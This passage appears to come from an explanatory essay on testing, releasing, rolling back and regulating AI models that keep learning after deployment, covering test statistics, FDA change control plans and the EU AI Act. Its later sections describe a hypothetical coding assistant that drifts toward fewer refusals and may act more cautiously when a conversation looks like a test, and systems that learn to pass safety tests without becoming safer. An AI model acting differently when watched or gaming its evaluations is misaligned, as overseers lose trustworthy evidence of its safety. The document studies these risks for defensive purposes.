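5. Extend the release in steps, keeping the old version ready to run.

If the candidate kept learning during the tests, the developer would release something slightly different from what they had tested. Bakman and colleagues proved that testing a model's outputs before an update cannot guarantee how it behaves afterwards, so the tests also have to follow the update.

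| Test | Example | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| New skill | Buys the right ticket | No clear gain over the current version |
| Old skills | Plans a route with five errands | A loss of more than 1 point |
| Common sense | Assumes that a new shoe shop opens on Fridays | Defaults or exceptions fall below their minimum |
| Calibration | Is right about 90% of the time when 90% confident | More confident mistakes, even with refitted thresholds |
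| Past corrections | Still avoids Hadley's on Fridays | The assistant has lost a correction that matters |
| Safety | Asks before spending money, and stops when told to | Any serious failure |

### How many questions a test needs

A test is only a sample of possible questions, so its score is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

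$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy, this is 1.5 points with 400 questions and 0.3 points with 10,000.

If each version answers a separate set of 400 questions, both scores contain chance error, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points. A candidate as good as the current version would then score at least 2 points lower about one time in six. With 10,000 questions each, a 2-point loss would be nearly five standard errors and almost certainly real.

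Giving both versions the same questions makes a small test more informative, because neither can be unlucky enough to get the harder set. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current version right | 350 | 10 |
| Current version wrong | 2 | 38 |

The current version scores 90% and the candidate 88%. Only the 12 questions on which they differ help determine which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time. Comparing the versions question by question reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.1 points to about 0.9.

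The paired test loses its advantage if the two versions make unrelated mistakes. If the update gets 40 questions wrong that the old version got right, and fixes 32 that it got wrong, the loss is still 2 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten. Most updates change few answers, so the paired test is usually much better. If 3% of answers change, a developer needs about 1,900 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With separate questions, each version would need about 11,000.

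Running several tests makes it more likely that a harmless candidate will be rejected. If each of the six tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless candidate, and the errors are independent, about 26% of harmless candidates will fail at least one. Retesting a failed candidate on fresh questions is reasonable, but resubmitting slightly altered candidates until one passes is not, because if each bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven will pass.

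### Small losses that add up

If the gate allows each update to lose up to 1 percentage point of accuracy compared with the previous version, twenty updates could lower accuracy from 90% to 70%, and all would pass. At the five-hour intervals that Cursor has used, this could happen in just over four days.

Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up beyond a set limit over successive updates. If the original version scored 90% and every candidate must score within 1 point of that, none below 89% should pass, barring measurement error. The developer can still compare each candidate with the previous version to find which update caused a loss.

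The reference sometimes has to change, for example when tax rules do. A person should then replace the outdated questions and record why. Resetting the whole reference to the latest version's scores would bring back the original problem. Keeping a second, rarely used set of questions also helps, because a developer who keeps choosing updates by the same 1,900 questions will gradually favour versions that happen to do well on them.

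### Releasing in stages and going back

Releasing an update to 1% of users first can reveal faults that the tests missed, but rare faults may take many conversations to appear. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The trial version also needs its own copy of any shared memory, because otherwise the notes it writes can spread its mistakes to the other 99% of users.

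Restoring saved weights is easy, but it doesn't undo everything else that has changed since the developer saved them. Suppose the assistant has run for two weeks when the developer finds that it misreads some opening hours. It has written thousands of notes in that time, and the restored version will read them. Some of the notes contain mistakes, but deleting them all would also discard people's corrections. The developer can limit the damage by labelling each note with the version that wrote it and the evidence it came from. A note that quotes a user is probably safe to keep, while one that the assistant inferred from a website needs checking.

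Restoring a backup can also bring back data that should stay deleted. If a user asked the company to delete their address last week, an older copy of the memory may still contain it. The company therefore has to keep a list of deletions and repeat those deletions after restoring a backup. If the assistant has trained on the address, removing it is much harder.

Other systems may also depend on the new version. A payment program might rely on its format for train tickets, and another model might have been trained on its answers. Restoring the old version can break the payment program, and it doesn't repair the other model or return a ticket bought by mistake. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, and a developer should rehearse the process to find out how long its own system would take.

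### Tests made for a fixed model

This procedure works when a developer releases versions one at a time. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan asks what would happen if every Fortune 500 company had its own model that updated every minute. That would create about 263 million versions a year. Standard safety tests assume a static model, and they cost too much to repeat continually.

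Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable, because a system that learns from them may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. Developers can prevent this direct learning by testing a frozen copy and then deleting it, but they can still end up choosing versions that suit the test.

Chan suggests some checks that take less work. Software can classify a system's behaviour as it runs, and probes that read a network's internal signals can do this about as well as a language model with a fraction of the computation. Metamorphic testing checks the relation between answers, so it doesn't need a known right answer for each. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, and this test still applies when the laws change. But a car that breaks the law consistently would pass. Chan notes that researchers haven't yet applied these methods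 to continual learning, and thinks the methods are probably not enough.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez explains how safety test results could stop being valid even if nobody attacks the system. An imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, its weights change with every interaction. Security researchers teach it about software flaws for legitimate reasons. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test.

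Barez's proposals include automatically retesting a system once it has changed by more than a set amount from its tested state, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. He also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour are still intact. For example, monitoring 50 features that produce refusals would be quicker than trying every possible harmful request. He acknowledges that suitable tools don't exist yet. Kaplan's results suggest that warnings from such checks would also be hard to interpret, since harmless training shifted a model's internal signals too.

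Barez treats memory as a lesser problem because it is easier to correct than weights, but changes in memory can still make test results outdated. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings and access to information can change what a fixed model does across sessions. It recommends testing whole histories, for example to check whether a system grows more certain about an unresolved question.

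### Evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, develop this idea for all kinds of continual learning. (Barez is one of the colleagues.) They describe a system by its capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as refuse or tell the truth. As the system learns, this profile changes, and its path over time is a trajectory. Testing every user's version after every change would be impossible, so they propose to study many possible paths in advance:

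1. Evaluators put copies of the system through long series of sessions in a controlled environment. Some series follow a script, some use simulated users who react to the system, and some let the system choose what to do next.
2. The copies learn as they would after release.
3. At intervals, the evaluators suspend learning and test each copy's capabilities and propensities.
4. The results train a monitor to predict how a system's profile will change, given its present state and the inputs it is about to receive.
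5. After release, the monitor makes the same kind of forecast for real users' versions. If a forecast looks bad or becomes unreliable, a circuit-breaker pauses learning or undoes some of it.

The method could reveal side effects that nobody thought to test for before release. In one cited case, a model began to mention goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality.

It also has two possible obstacles. First, a system's path may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If a difference of 0.01 points between two copies doubled with every update, it would exceed 10 points after ten updates. Second, a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Even if every tested copy settles into a good pattern, a bad one may still exist. If 100 test runs all end well, as many as 3% of runs could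 still end badly, or 30,000 among a million users. That estimate also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, but an attacker would look for unusual inputs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to design systems that avoid these problems. One option is a contractive update rule, under which differences between copies shrink. This would make forecasts easier, but I expect that lessons nobody repeats would also fade.

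The paper also argues that existing output filters are not enough, because they can still block plainly harmful answers but may miss new kinds of bad behaviour or catch them too late. That seems right, though the paper is a proposal and doesn't test its own monitors. The best precedent it offers is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in a single context.

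Parts of the method are already practical. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) runs a system through an ordered schedule of problems and changes the environment along the way. Its scores measure success at the tasks, and a rising score doesn't prove lasting improvement. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a gain also has to last through delay and interference, remain open to revision and carry over to new tasks. Simulated users have limits too, because a program that imitates distress or dependence can't establish how real people would be affected.

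### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for planned updates to medical devices. Manufacturers generally have to submit a new application when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

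A plan has three parts:

- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making them, which covers managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and carrying out the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes as the plan describes, without a new submission for each one.

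The maker of the hospital's lung model might plan to retrain it every six months on images from new scanners. The plan could require testing on 2,000 recent X-rays that the model has never trained on, a minimum detection rate for each age group, and a way to restore the old version. If the retrained model passes, the maker can release it. Training the model to detect a second disease may need its own review if the plan doesn't mention it.

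The FDA's guidance is a set of recommendations, so manufacturers can propose another approach that complies with the law. The plans work well for periodic retraining but much less well for open-ended learning, because nobody can list in advance everything a system might learn from its users.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has similar rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and migration. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

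Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a substantial modification as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* excludes changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

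Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. If the program's documentation describes retraining every three months, with fixed tests and limits, those updates need no new assessment. If the company later adapts the program to choose which employees to dismiss, it has to assess the program again because the intended purpose has changed.

Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. If the program ranks graduates of one college too low, employers will hire few of them, and the program will get little evidence of its mistake. Interviewing a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random would provide more evidence.

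These duties don't apply yet. For stand-alone systems such as the hiring program, an amending regulation moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

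### Would periodic review be enough?

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that rules written for finished products will leave gaps when models keep learning after release. Some laws, including parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to regulate. Training compute becomes a poor guide if a model can gain dangerous abilities in use. An audit before release would also miss what a model learns later, for example in a pharmaceutical laboratory. Rules for developers have the same weakness when important changes happen while others are using the model.

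One option is to review systems again after release. The EU plans to require providers of high-risk systems to collect and examine experience from their use, and the preamble to its AI Act gives systems that continue to learn as a reason for doing so. For a single hospital model that changes twice a year, regular review seems sufficient.

Review timing matters for systems that change quickly, because a fault that appears at a random time between yearly reviews runs for six months on average before anyone looks. Reviews should therefore depend on how much a system has changed as well as on the calendar, which is the idea behind Barez's drift limits.

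A million personal versions are harder to check, but inspectors could test a random sample. If 1% of versions had a fault, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty version. If only 1 in 10,000 had it, the chance would be about 3%, so sampling can't rule out rare dangers. Inspecting personal versions can also expose what they have learned about their users, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous, individual monitoring would raise privacy concerns.

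Review doesn't settle who is liable either. In his example, a developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent unintentionally makes it discriminate through ordinary use. The agent caused the change but probably knows least about how to prevent it. A good update log could show when the discrimination began and what the model had learned just before. A court or legislature would still have to decide how much of the harm each should pay for.
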